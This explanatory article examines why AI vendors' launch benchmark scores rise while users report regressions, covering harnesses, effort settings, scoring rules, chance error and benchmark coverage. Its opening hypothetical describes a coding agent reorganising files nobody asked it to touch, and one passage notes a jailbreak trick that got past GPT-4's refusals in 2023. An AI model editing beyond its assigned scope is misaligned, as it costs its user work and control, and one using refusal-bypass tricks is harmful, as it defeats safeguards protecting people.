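# Why AI vendors report benchmark gains while users report regressions

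## What is being compared: launch scores, deployed products and user reports

AI companies usually announce a new language model with a table of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a launch score is a result the vendor publishes at release. Launch scores tend to rise from one model to the next, but people who used the old version often report that the new one is worse at their own tasks.

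The pattern goes back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and has continued through many generations of models. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reviewed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI's graphs covered nine benchmarks, and on most of them its new models came close to the best scores of Anthropic's models at a much lower price, but most user feedback was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at the launch that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

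Vendors and users can both be right because they are describing different things. A launch score measures a model's performance under test conditions. Users receive a product, which consists of the model, the software around it, its settings and the servers that run it. A user's report is one person's judgement of that product, based on their own tasks and expectations.

### The terms in one coding example

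Suppose a developer maintains the billing code of a small web shop with the help of a coding agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, in her case a terminal and a file editor. Her workload, the mix of tasks she gives the agent, is two or three bug fixes a week, some renaming and writing tests. The vendor then releases an update and announces that its score on a public coding benchmark has risen from 70 to 78 percent. She asks the new version to correct a rounding error on invoices, the sort of job the old version finished in one go. It corrects the rounding but also reorganises two files she never mentioned, and she spends the afternoon restoring them. This is a regression, a worse result on a task or workload after an update than before it.

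The developer's bad Monday is compatible with the 78 percent. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent reported problems from popular Python projects and then runs each project's tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others, and that models went from 40 percent to over 80 percent in a year. Two needlessly reorganised files don't affect the result if the tests still pass. The article also separates capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and show what an agent can newly do, from regression tests, where the pass rate should stay near 100 percent because the agent has handled every task before. Launch scores normally come from capability tests, whereas the developer unintentionally ran a regression test.

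She may also be using something other than what the vendor tested. Every agent runs in a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and runs its steps. Anthropic's engineers note that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a score from the vendor's harness may not carry over to the one in her editor. Her reasoning effort setting may differ too. It controls how much a model thinks before it answers, trading quality against time and cost, and can change which model ranks first. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index when set to "max", but the leading models tied at 62 at the lower setting "xhigh". If the developer's subscription runs at a lower effort than the launch table, she has never used the configuration that scored 78 percent.

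A product name also doesn't always refer to one model. A snapshot is a dated model version that the vendor says will not change. In a July 2023 addition to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI told programmers that they could keep using one snapshot by requesting "gpt-4-0314", whereas plain "gpt-4" pointed to the latest version. Programs that used the plain name had moved to a new model in late June without any change to their code.

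Consumer apps can also use different models for different requests. Volný's *Google má problém*, a Czech news report from autumn 2026, says that Google's Gemini app can choose a model automatically based on the difficulty of the request, and that subscribers who reach certain limits can continue with a lighter one. It also cites a poll in which more than 60 percent of about 1,200 readers of the magazine *Android Authority* said Gemini had got worse in recent months. Those readers chose to vote, so the figure cannot be generalized to all users, and it cannot show which model each reader had used.

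### Three meanings of "it got worse"

A complaint that a model got worse may mean that the model lost an ability, that its behaviour changed, or that the person judging it now expects more.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University distinguish a model's abilities from its behaviour. According to them, a model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and costs so much that vendors do not repeat it. Vendors then fine-tune the model regularly, which is far cheaper. Fine-tuning shapes how the model responds to people and can bring out or suppress an ability. A model may therefore still be able to do a task that it no longer does when users prompt it the way they used to.

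If the developer adds "change nothing outside this function" and the agent complies, it can still make a small repair and only its default behaviour has changed. If no wording she tries works but the old snapshot still does the job, she has evidence that the ability was lost, though not proof, because she cannot try every wording.

But if she runs the old snapshot on the same invoice bug and it also reorganises the files, the most likely change is in what she will accept. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes this as a threshold. A person rejects answers that fall below it, so rejections increase when the threshold rises, even if the answers stay the same.

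### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

The first well-known dispute of this kind was about the difference between ability and behaviour. By May 2023 users on OpenAI's forum were complaining that GPT-4 struggled with things it used to do well, and in July *Business Insider* reported that users were calling it "lazier" and "dumber", according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). Some observers guessed that OpenAI had switched to smaller models to save money, but OpenAI denied degrading the model.

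That July the researchers Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published results that many readers took as proof. OpenAI offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, so the researchers could put identical questions to the two versions of each. One test asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number was prime, for 500 different numbers. GPT-4 got 97.6 percent right in March and 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with GPT-4's drop. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple*, wrongly told readers of *Fortune* that the percentages came from asking repeatedly about the single number 17077.

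Narayanan and Kapoor found that every one of those numbers was prime, so the right answer was always yes. On such a test, a model that does no arithmetic scores 100 percent if it always answers "prime" and 0 if it always answers "composite."

So the researchers also tested composite numbers. They used 500 products of two primes in the same range, roughly 1,000 to 20,000, and excluded any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The researchers also noticed that in its March answers the model listed possible divisors and stated that none divided the number, but never carried out a division. They concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task, and that only their guess had changed between March and June.

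They had a similar complaint about the code test, which counted an answer as correct only if it ran exactly as the model delivered it. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, so its answers failed whether or not the code itself worked.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised and extended the study. They added composite numbers to the prime test and scored the code again after removing any non-code text. The table gives GPT-4's main results.

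| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prime or not, primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Prime or not, with composites (revised version) | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy numbers" | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without the extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
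| Look-up questions through an agent harness | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | about 82% |

The two code rows show that the critics were right on that point. The model's programs had improved, but the score fell because of a few quotation marks. Users who pasted the code by hand would have seen an improvement, but the code would have broken for users whose software ran it automatically.

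On the look-up questions, the format mismatch hurt the March version instead. The researchers used LangChain, a popular harness that required replies in a set format. In one case they describe, the March version found the right answer, but LangChain could not read it and returned an error. It is hard to tell from the score how much of the jump from 1.2 to 37.8 percent came from format and how much from better research.

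The most extreme figure in the revised study comes from a test that asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. Compliance fell from 99.5 percent to 0.5 percent because the June version, which did use the brackets, wrote "Yes" with a capital letter.

The arithmetic results are harder to dismiss. In the revised prime test, the June version scored 51 percent, about the same as random guessing, which is consistent with the critics' account. The March version's 84 percent is less consistent with it, because a model that always answered "prime" would have got the composites wrong. The composites may have been easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor chose, but the March version must have correctly identified some of them.

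In the happy-number test, GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, with or without an instruction to reason step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Accuracy fell only when the prompt included the instruction, from 83.6 percent in March to 35.2 percent in June. Without the instruction, it rose slightly, from 27 to 32 percent. When given the instruction in March, the model wrote out its working, and its answers averaged more than 2,100 characters. In June it did not follow the instruction and replied in about ten characters.

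This looks like a change in behaviour, and a serious one for anybody who relied on that prompt. The figures don't show whether a different wording would have brought the working back. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study did not show a lost ability, though it also did not rule out that some abilities had been lost.

Some of the changes may have been deliberate. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, which would explain why the model answered fewer sensitive questions. A standard trick for getting around the model's refusals worked on 78 percent of those questions in March and 31 percent in June. Zou told Confino that tuning a model to do better on certain tasks can unintentionally make it worse at others. OpenAI made a similar point on 20 July 2023, writing that most of its measurements had improved with the new version but that performance might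 get worse on some tasks. It also extended the life of the March snapshots from September 2023 to at least June 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor granted that the distinction between lost ability and changed behaviour may be little comfort to users. People spend a long time finding prompts and routines that work for them, and when behaviour shifts, those routines can fail just as if the ability had gone. Others doubted that much had changed. The programmer Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought it more likely that people were noticing more of the flaws as the novelty wore off, though he also objected that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed without release notes. Later incidents did involve confirmed faults, including a botched server upgrade at Anthropic in August 2025. Willison singled that one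 out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* because complaints of declining quality so often prove unfounded.

When a launch score goes up and a user reports a decline, any of these causes may be at work, alone or together:

- The vendor chose tasks, a harness and a reasoning effort that differ from the user's.
- The benchmark leaves out much of the work that the user does.
- The model's output passes the test but is not fit to use.
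- A higher average hides tasks that the new version now fails, or results that vary from one run to the next.
- The vendor changed the product or the servers around the model.
- The user's standard rose.

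## How a vendor produces a launch score

To produce a launch score, a vendor chooses the benchmark, the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the rival models to list beside the result. Each choice can be reasonable and still make the score differ from the performance users will see.

A vendor first chooses which benchmarks to report. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, along with a cheaper model, Sol. The first result in its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is Astra's record score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Two of the other tests, GDPval v2 and LifeVal, are OpenAI's own. thezvi thought OpenAI had picked its charts to show off its lower prices. OpenAI did include one chart on which Astra lost, the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort scored 65 to Astra's 62, according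 to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

### The 5.5-point lead on Agents' Last Exam

OpenAI claimed that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5 percent of the cost. It also claimed that Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, built the benchmark with more than 250 industry experts, who contributed projects that had once taken them days or weeks. An agent receives a description and input files on a virtual machine, works with the software installed there, and saves its results in an output folder. A program scores the results from 0 to 1 against the experts' references or criteria, and the agent cannot see the reference files. One task is to lay out a circuit board from a schematic, and another is to find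 out why a payment system keeps failing.

A vendor can turn these task scores into a single number in two ways. The pass rate is the share of tasks the agent completes in full. The partial-credit score is the average score over all tasks, so a half-finished spreadsheet still earns some credit. OpenAI used partial credit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

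The choice can change which model wins. Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the test, runs a public leaderboard for the current version (*Agents' Last Exam v1.1*) and keeps an archived one for the first version (*Agents' Last Exam*). Both boards list GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Version and scoring rule | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 (147 tasks), pass rate | 34.2% | 38.2% |
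| Version 1 (147 tasks), partial credit | 59.3% | 63.2% |
| Version 1.1 (122 tasks), pass rate | 42.6% | 43.4% |
| Version 1.1 (122 tasks), partial credit | 73.1% | 71.6% |

Opus 5.5 leads in three of the four rows. A vendor that wanted to rank GPT-6 Astra first could truthfully do so by citing the fourth.

The table also shows GPT-6 Astra gaining almost 14 points of partial credit between benchmark versions, under the same product name. Anybody who compares a score from September with one from November can easily mistake the effect of the new task set for an improvement in the model. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, a page that tracks published scores, shows a rise of 32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November 2026, from a Kimi model's 43.2 percent to a Google result of 75.8 percent. Google's figure is an average with partial credit, whereas Kimi's must be a pass rate, since Snorkel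 AI gives that model a pass rate of 43.4 percent and a partial-credit score of 74.4. Most of the rise comes from the change in scoring rule.

Snorkel AI's version 1.1 board listed neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026, so nobody can check the 5.5-point difference between them there. If OpenAI used the board's 73.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra as its baseline, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 78.3 percent and Fable 5.2 about 72.8 percent.

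IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI compared Astra at the effort setting "xhigh" with Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting. This probably didn't help Astra's score, since more effort usually raises a score or leaves it about the same. But it matters a great deal for the claim that Fable 5.2 costs twenty times as much per task. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) gives the price of the earlier Fable 5 and 5.1 as $10 per million tokens (units of text) of input and $50 per million of output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. If Fable 5.2 kept its predecessors' prices, the price difference is too small to explain a twentyfold gap. Most of the gap must then come from how much text each model read and wrote, which depends heavily on the effort setting. thezvi suspected that there was no good reason to run Fable 5.2 at its maximum. A customer who runs it one step lower may find the saving from switching to Astra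 much smaller than advertised.

The number of tasks also differed. Astra's average covered all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that triggered a fallback model. Anthropic's safety rules make Fable models refuse some requests, which a different Claude model can then answer.

Based on the estimated scores above, full marks on all nine excluded tasks would have raised Fable 5.2's average by about 2 points and cut Astra's lead from the published 5.5 points to 3.5. Zeros on all nine would have widened the lead to almost 11. A different rule for refusals could therefore have put the lead anywhere in that range, but could not have reversed the order.

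On other tests, the rule for counting refusals can change the score greatly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from the testing firm Vals AI for the earlier Fable 5. With its fallback switched on, the model scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and came second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56 percent and came 94th. Yet the firm's overall index moved only from 75.14 to 74.92. The higher GPQA score is relevant to users whose software passes refused questions to the fallback model, while those who have switched the fallback off will see performance closer to the lower score.

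### How much of the lead could be chance

A score on 122 tasks is an estimate of how the agent would do on the much larger set of similar tasks that the benchmark could have included. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a pass rate of 50 percent on 122 tasks, that is about 4.5 points. A rough 95 percent range extends two standard errors each way, so a measured 50 percent is compatible with a true pass rate from 41 to 59 percent.

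The difference between two scores has a larger standard error than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. If two agents had each run on its own random set of 122 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be 4.5 times the square root of 2, or 6.4 points, which is more than the lead OpenAI reported.

Partial credit reduces the standard error because a task score such as 0.6 sits closer to the average than a 0 or a 1. GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6 percent of the version 1.1 tasks and averaged 73.1 percent overall, so the remaining tasks averaged about 53 percent. The standard error would be 2.1 points if every one of those tasks earned exactly that, and 4.0 points if each earned either almost nothing or almost everything. The difference between two separate scores of this kind would have a standard error of 3.0 to 5.7 points. OpenAI's lead would then be between one and two standard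 errors, which is suggestive but short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Pairing the scores task by task reduces the error further. Both agents worked on mostly the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so part of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Suppose one agent passes seven more of the 122 tasks than another, a lead of 5.7 points. If it passed 16 tasks that the other failed and failed 9 that the other passed, the standard error of the lead is 4.1 points, and chance could plausibly explain the lead. If those counts were 8 and 1, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and chance would be a poor explanation. The lead is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the task-by-task results. For Astra and Fable 5.2, the pairing would cover the 113 tasks that both scores include.

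With partial credit and a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' task scores, the standard error of OpenAI's 5.5-point difference would be between about 2 and 4 points. Astra was probably ahead on tasks of this kind, but the lead could be 1 point or 10.

 At an error of 4 points, a true lead of zero would not be surprising either.

### The harness and the machines

On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness makes a bigger difference than the choice of model. The benchmark places an agent in game-like environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's models in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi quotes those for the two newer models. The dollar figures are the cost of the run.

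| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% ($24,200) | 100% ($4,100) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% ($5,500) | 98.2% ($1,500) |

The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. For example, if an agent worked out the function of a red square ten moves ago, it does not have to do so again.

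Sol in the Provider Adapter beats the larger GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness by 28 points, at about a sixteenth of the cost. Astra leads Sol by 15.4 points when both run in one harness and by 1.8 in the other. Astra's own results in the two harnesses are not perfectly comparable, because ARC Prize reports the Standard result at "max" effort and the Provider Adapter result at "high".

In September OpenAI printed the 99.9 percent in its launch table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains in a footnote that its harness changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes did not specifically target this benchmark. Matching real-world use is the best argument for a vendor's own harness. People who use Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, get software that manages long conversations for them, and a test without that software would understate what they can do. Forcing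 every model into one neutral harness can also handicap a model designed to work with particular tools. Snorkel AI mostly follows the same principle on its board, testing Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

Critics drew a different conclusion from the same numbers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter setup behind Astra's score. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9 percent beside 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, and the footnote about the harness mentioned only Astra. If Opus 5 ran in the Standard harness, the matching figure for Astra is 62.7 percent, and the lead shrinks from about 70 points to about 32. The higher score is fair evidence of what OpenAI's model and software can do together, but poor evidence of how much better the model is than a rival's, or of how well it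 will work for a developer whose software discards the model's earlier reasoning.

The memory and processing power available during a test also affect the score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which an agent carries out in a terminal. Only the limits on memory and processing power changed. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the tightest ones.

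Some of the difference came from infrastructure failures, such as the system killing a process after a brief spike in memory use. These failures affected 5.8 percent of tasks under the tightest limits and only 0.5 percent without limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented such crashes, and the success rate hardly changed. Beyond that point, the agent could solve tasks in ways that had not been possible before, such as installing large software libraries or running tests that need a lot of memory. More resources therefore make the test easier and favour agents that rely on heavy tools over agents that write lean code. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added about 1.5 points. Anthropic advised readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers had documented and matched the setup. Few launch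 tables give enough detail for readers to check whether the setups matched.

### Attempts, rivals and blank cells

A launch score can also count more than one attempt at each task. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If Sol had the same independent chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 96 percent within four. It solved far fewer because it kept failing many of the same tasks. A four-attempt score is useful to someone who can check every answer and discard the bad ones, but most people asking for a bug fix want the first attempt to work.

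Vendors can also set a stricter rule and count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every attempt. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly in all five attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual measures, success in one attempt or in at least one of several, show the upper end of what a model can do and hide how often it fails at easy things.

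OpenAI's notes to the September table give unusual detail about how it filled in the other columns. Evaluation scores "are the maximum at any effort," so two figures in the same column may come from different effort settings. OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its API, and warned that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because its instructions and tools differ. For one coding benchmark, it also instructed Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and to produce "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI said this instruction resembled part of Codex's own and was not tuned for the test. Developers who build their own harness instead of using Codex have to add such wording themselves.

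Fair scores for rivals' models are harder to produce. On a computer-aided design benchmark, OpenAI published Claude results that reflected three changes to the test described in Anthropic's documentation. On a computer-use benchmark, it used the official settings for Claude instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. On a health benchmark, it ran the Claude models itself and let Opus 5 answer where Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI disclosed these choices in footnotes, but a reader who looks only at the score columns would assume that all the numbers came from one procedure.

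Many cells in the table are empty. The row for Agents' Last Exam has a score for Claude Fable 5 but none for the newer Fable 5.1. Three tests in biology and chemistry have scores only for OpenAI's models, so they offer no comparison with rivals. An empty cell may mean that a rival refused the tasks, that no comparable result existed or that nobody paid for the run, and the table alone doesn't show which. OpenAI did include results where it trailed, such as its 57.2 percent against Fable 5.1's 65.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

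### Picking the best of many results

Suppose a vendor tests ten equally good versions of a model. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. If the standard deviation is 4.5 points, the winner will look almost 7 points better than it is. The expected excess is about 0.6 standard deviations with two versions and about 2 with 27.

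This can happen without cheating. A team tries several prompts, harnesses or training runs, keeps the best, and reports its score. The 7-point excess is close to a worst case. When all ten versions are tested on the same tasks, an easy or hard set affects them all, so picking the winner exploits only the luck that differs between them. If that luck has a standard deviation of 2 points, the excess is about 3 points. In practice, versions also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Running the winner again on new tasks shows how much.

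OpenAI's rule of reporting the best score at any effort level slightly favors lucky results. LLM Reference lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6.1 Terra on the first version of Agents' Last Exam: 55.9 percent at low effort, 57.6 at medium, 57.2 at high, 58.5 at xhigh and 60.0 at max. The upward trend looks real, but medium beats high, which suggests that chance moves these scores by at least a few tenths of a point. The Chinese company MiniMax had two official results for its M3.1 Flash model on that benchmark, 29.6 percent in the Claude Code harness and 27.0 in the Codex harness, and it published the higher one. On version 1.1, the model passed 29.5 percent of tasks in both. Claude Code's advantage disappeared, as one would expect if luck had produced much of it, though the task set had changed, so this isn't a clean repeat.

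A vendor may also produce its score with a version that it never releases. OpenAI's o3-preview scored nearly 80 percent on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, at a much higher cost than competing models. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that ARC Prize later confirmed weaker results for the publicly released o3.

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known example. In April 2025 Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The rating put Maverick second on the leaderboard. Meta noted on its chart that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation. Users who found Llama 4 disappointing after seeing the rating had used the downloadable version, a different model that entered the leaderboard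 at about 32nd place. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was customised.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the Llama 4 case was part of a wider practice. LMArena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the ones they chose. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. To measure how much ratings vary by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart. They also argued that large companies benefited from the voting data, because their models appeared in far more comparisons and the companies could train on what voters asked and preferred.

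LMArena disputed much of this. It replied that private testing was an announced policy open to every provider, and that it is not unfair for one provider to submit more versions than others. It also objected that the simulation used to estimate the benefit of choosing among many versions treated them as equally good, and so attributed differences in their ratings to luck. It added that a company cannot simply keep the best rating from its private tests, because the public leaderboard shows the rating of the model the company releases.

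The last point answers the statistical complaint well, provided that the released model collects enough new votes. Early luck then has little effect on the rating, and the company has merely used the site to find the version that voters like best. The point answers the complaint about access less well, because a company that tests 27 versions learns more about voters' tastes than a university group that tests one. New votes also don't change what the rating measures. A version chosen because voters preferred its answers in short comparisons may be no better at a longer task, such as a week of bookkeeping.

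## The parts of the work that benchmarks cover

Even if a vendor used fair settings and compared its model with properly matched rivals, the launch score would describe only the tasks in the benchmark. Test-makers choose tasks they can score, and much ordinary work is hard to score.

### What makes a task easy to benchmark

A tester has to give each task to many models and judge every answer by the same rule. This is easy if the request is clear, a program or an answer key can check the result, and everything the model needs fits into one prompt or folder. "Fix this function so that these four tests pass" meets all three conditions. "Make our pricing page less confusing" is harder to test because it meets none of them. Someone has to know what confuses the customers, and two good designers could solve the problem with quite different pages.

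With enough effort, testers can make messier work checkable. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests professional reasoning over 100 PDF documents, with 4,592 pages of text, tables, footnotes and exclusions. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, about 13 per document, and a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2 percent in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But the model still receives one complete request and gives one answer. It can't ask what the reader needs the answer for, and nobody sends the answer back with comments.

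Tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train on. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, points out that developers can generate any number of maths problems with known answers and use software to verify the results. He thinks the same applies to coding, whereas nobody can verify a military strategy this way. If so, benchmarked skills will tend to improve fastest even when a vendor never trains on the benchmark itself. Vendors also train models on people's ratings of answers, which works for prose too, but human ratings cost more and raters disagree.

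Benchmarks rarely include vague requests. In *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, a Tom's Guide writer reports favourably on a website she asked the model to make to organise her family's week. In a prompt of about 200 words, she described the calendar, the meal planner and the chore tracker, required every button to work, and told the model not to ask questions. A request that detailed is close to a benchmark task. Someone who types "make us something to keep track of the kids" leaves those decisions to the model.

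A model can get better at the first kind of request and worse at the second. The media company Every, whose staff try new models on their own work, reviewed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 under the headline "Opus 4.7 Stopped Reading Between the Lines" (Parrott, 2026, in *Vibe Check*). In its summary of an Opus review, evidently the same one, Every praises the model as the best yet for well-specified coding tasks but warns that it "won't fill in the gaps for you anymore". One user who took notes on the review decided that tasks queued for an agent now needed clearer acceptance criteria and scope limits. A benchmark with ready-made instructions doesn't measure the time users spend writing these.

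Testing long projects takes a lot of work for a different reason. Suppose the developer with the billing code accepts a clumsy repair in March, and in June she loses two days because of it when she adds a new tax rate. A test that ends when the repair works doesn't measure that delay. To measure it, the tester would have to continue the project for months, with new requirements and perhaps one or two simulated colleagues.

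Writing style is hard to score because readers want different things. A program can check whether a memo contains the right revenue figure, but not whether it sounds like the person who will sign it. Testers can have people or another model choose between two drafts, but this measures an average preference, and a user with a strong house style may dislike the draft most judges chose.

### What people ask models to do

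How much real use benchmarks leave out depends on the user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used language models to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29 percent of messages, writing and looking for information about 24 percent each, and computer programming 4.2 percent. Among work-related messages, writing was the largest category at 40 percent. About two-thirds of writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user supplied.

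Anthropic's customers have a different mix of tasks. For its September 2025 Economic Index report, the company matched a million conversations from its Claude app to the task descriptions in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36 percent of the conversations. The share was 44 percent in a sample of traffic from businesses and programmers who connect their own software to Claude.

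A coding benchmark is therefore relevant to roughly one consumer ChatGPT message in 25, but to more than a third of Claude use. Both figures are over a year old, and the ChatGPT study left out business accounts, where programming is probably more common. Counting messages also gives too little weight to long jobs, because one coding request can take an agent an hour while a cooking question takes seconds.

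OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 are closer to the second mix than the first. Of the nine benchmarks that thezvi lists, two test scientific work, two test professional projects in general, and there is one each for coding, computer-aided design, legal assignments and workflow automation. The ninth is the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. None mainly tests editing, prose style or everyday advice, although the legal and professional tests involve written documents. OpenAI also said that GPT-6.2 Sol had beaten GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, its own test of challenging everyday tasks.

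Two studies have compared benchmarks with real work more systematically. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched more than 72,000 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The agent benchmarks concentrated heavily on programming, while most jobs and wages are in other fields. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) used surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses of LLMs: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. It found benchmarks suitable for comparing models on only four of these.

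Such studies can overstate coverage, because they match tasks mainly by subject or skill. A multiple-choice question on contract law and a client's muddled email about a lease both count as legal work, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Benchmarks built from real work

Vendors can reply that newer benchmarks use real work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on work they had produced in their jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as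 good as the human's in 47.6 percent of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 38.8 percent.

This answers much of the objection about content. The judges see layout and tone as well as facts, so style can affect the result. But each task comes with a full brief and its files, and the model submits its work once. To test how much the full brief helped, OpenAI's researchers cut prompts to 42 percent of their original length by leaving out context such as where to find particular data, and GPT-5 did worse.

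Later versions have changed the set-up. For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis gives every model web access and a command line through the same harness, and publishes Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1890 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 1769. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 121-point lead should win about two out of three direct comparisons.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, which uses longer assignments from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. Because the test is internal, outsiders cannot check whether its tasks resemble their own.

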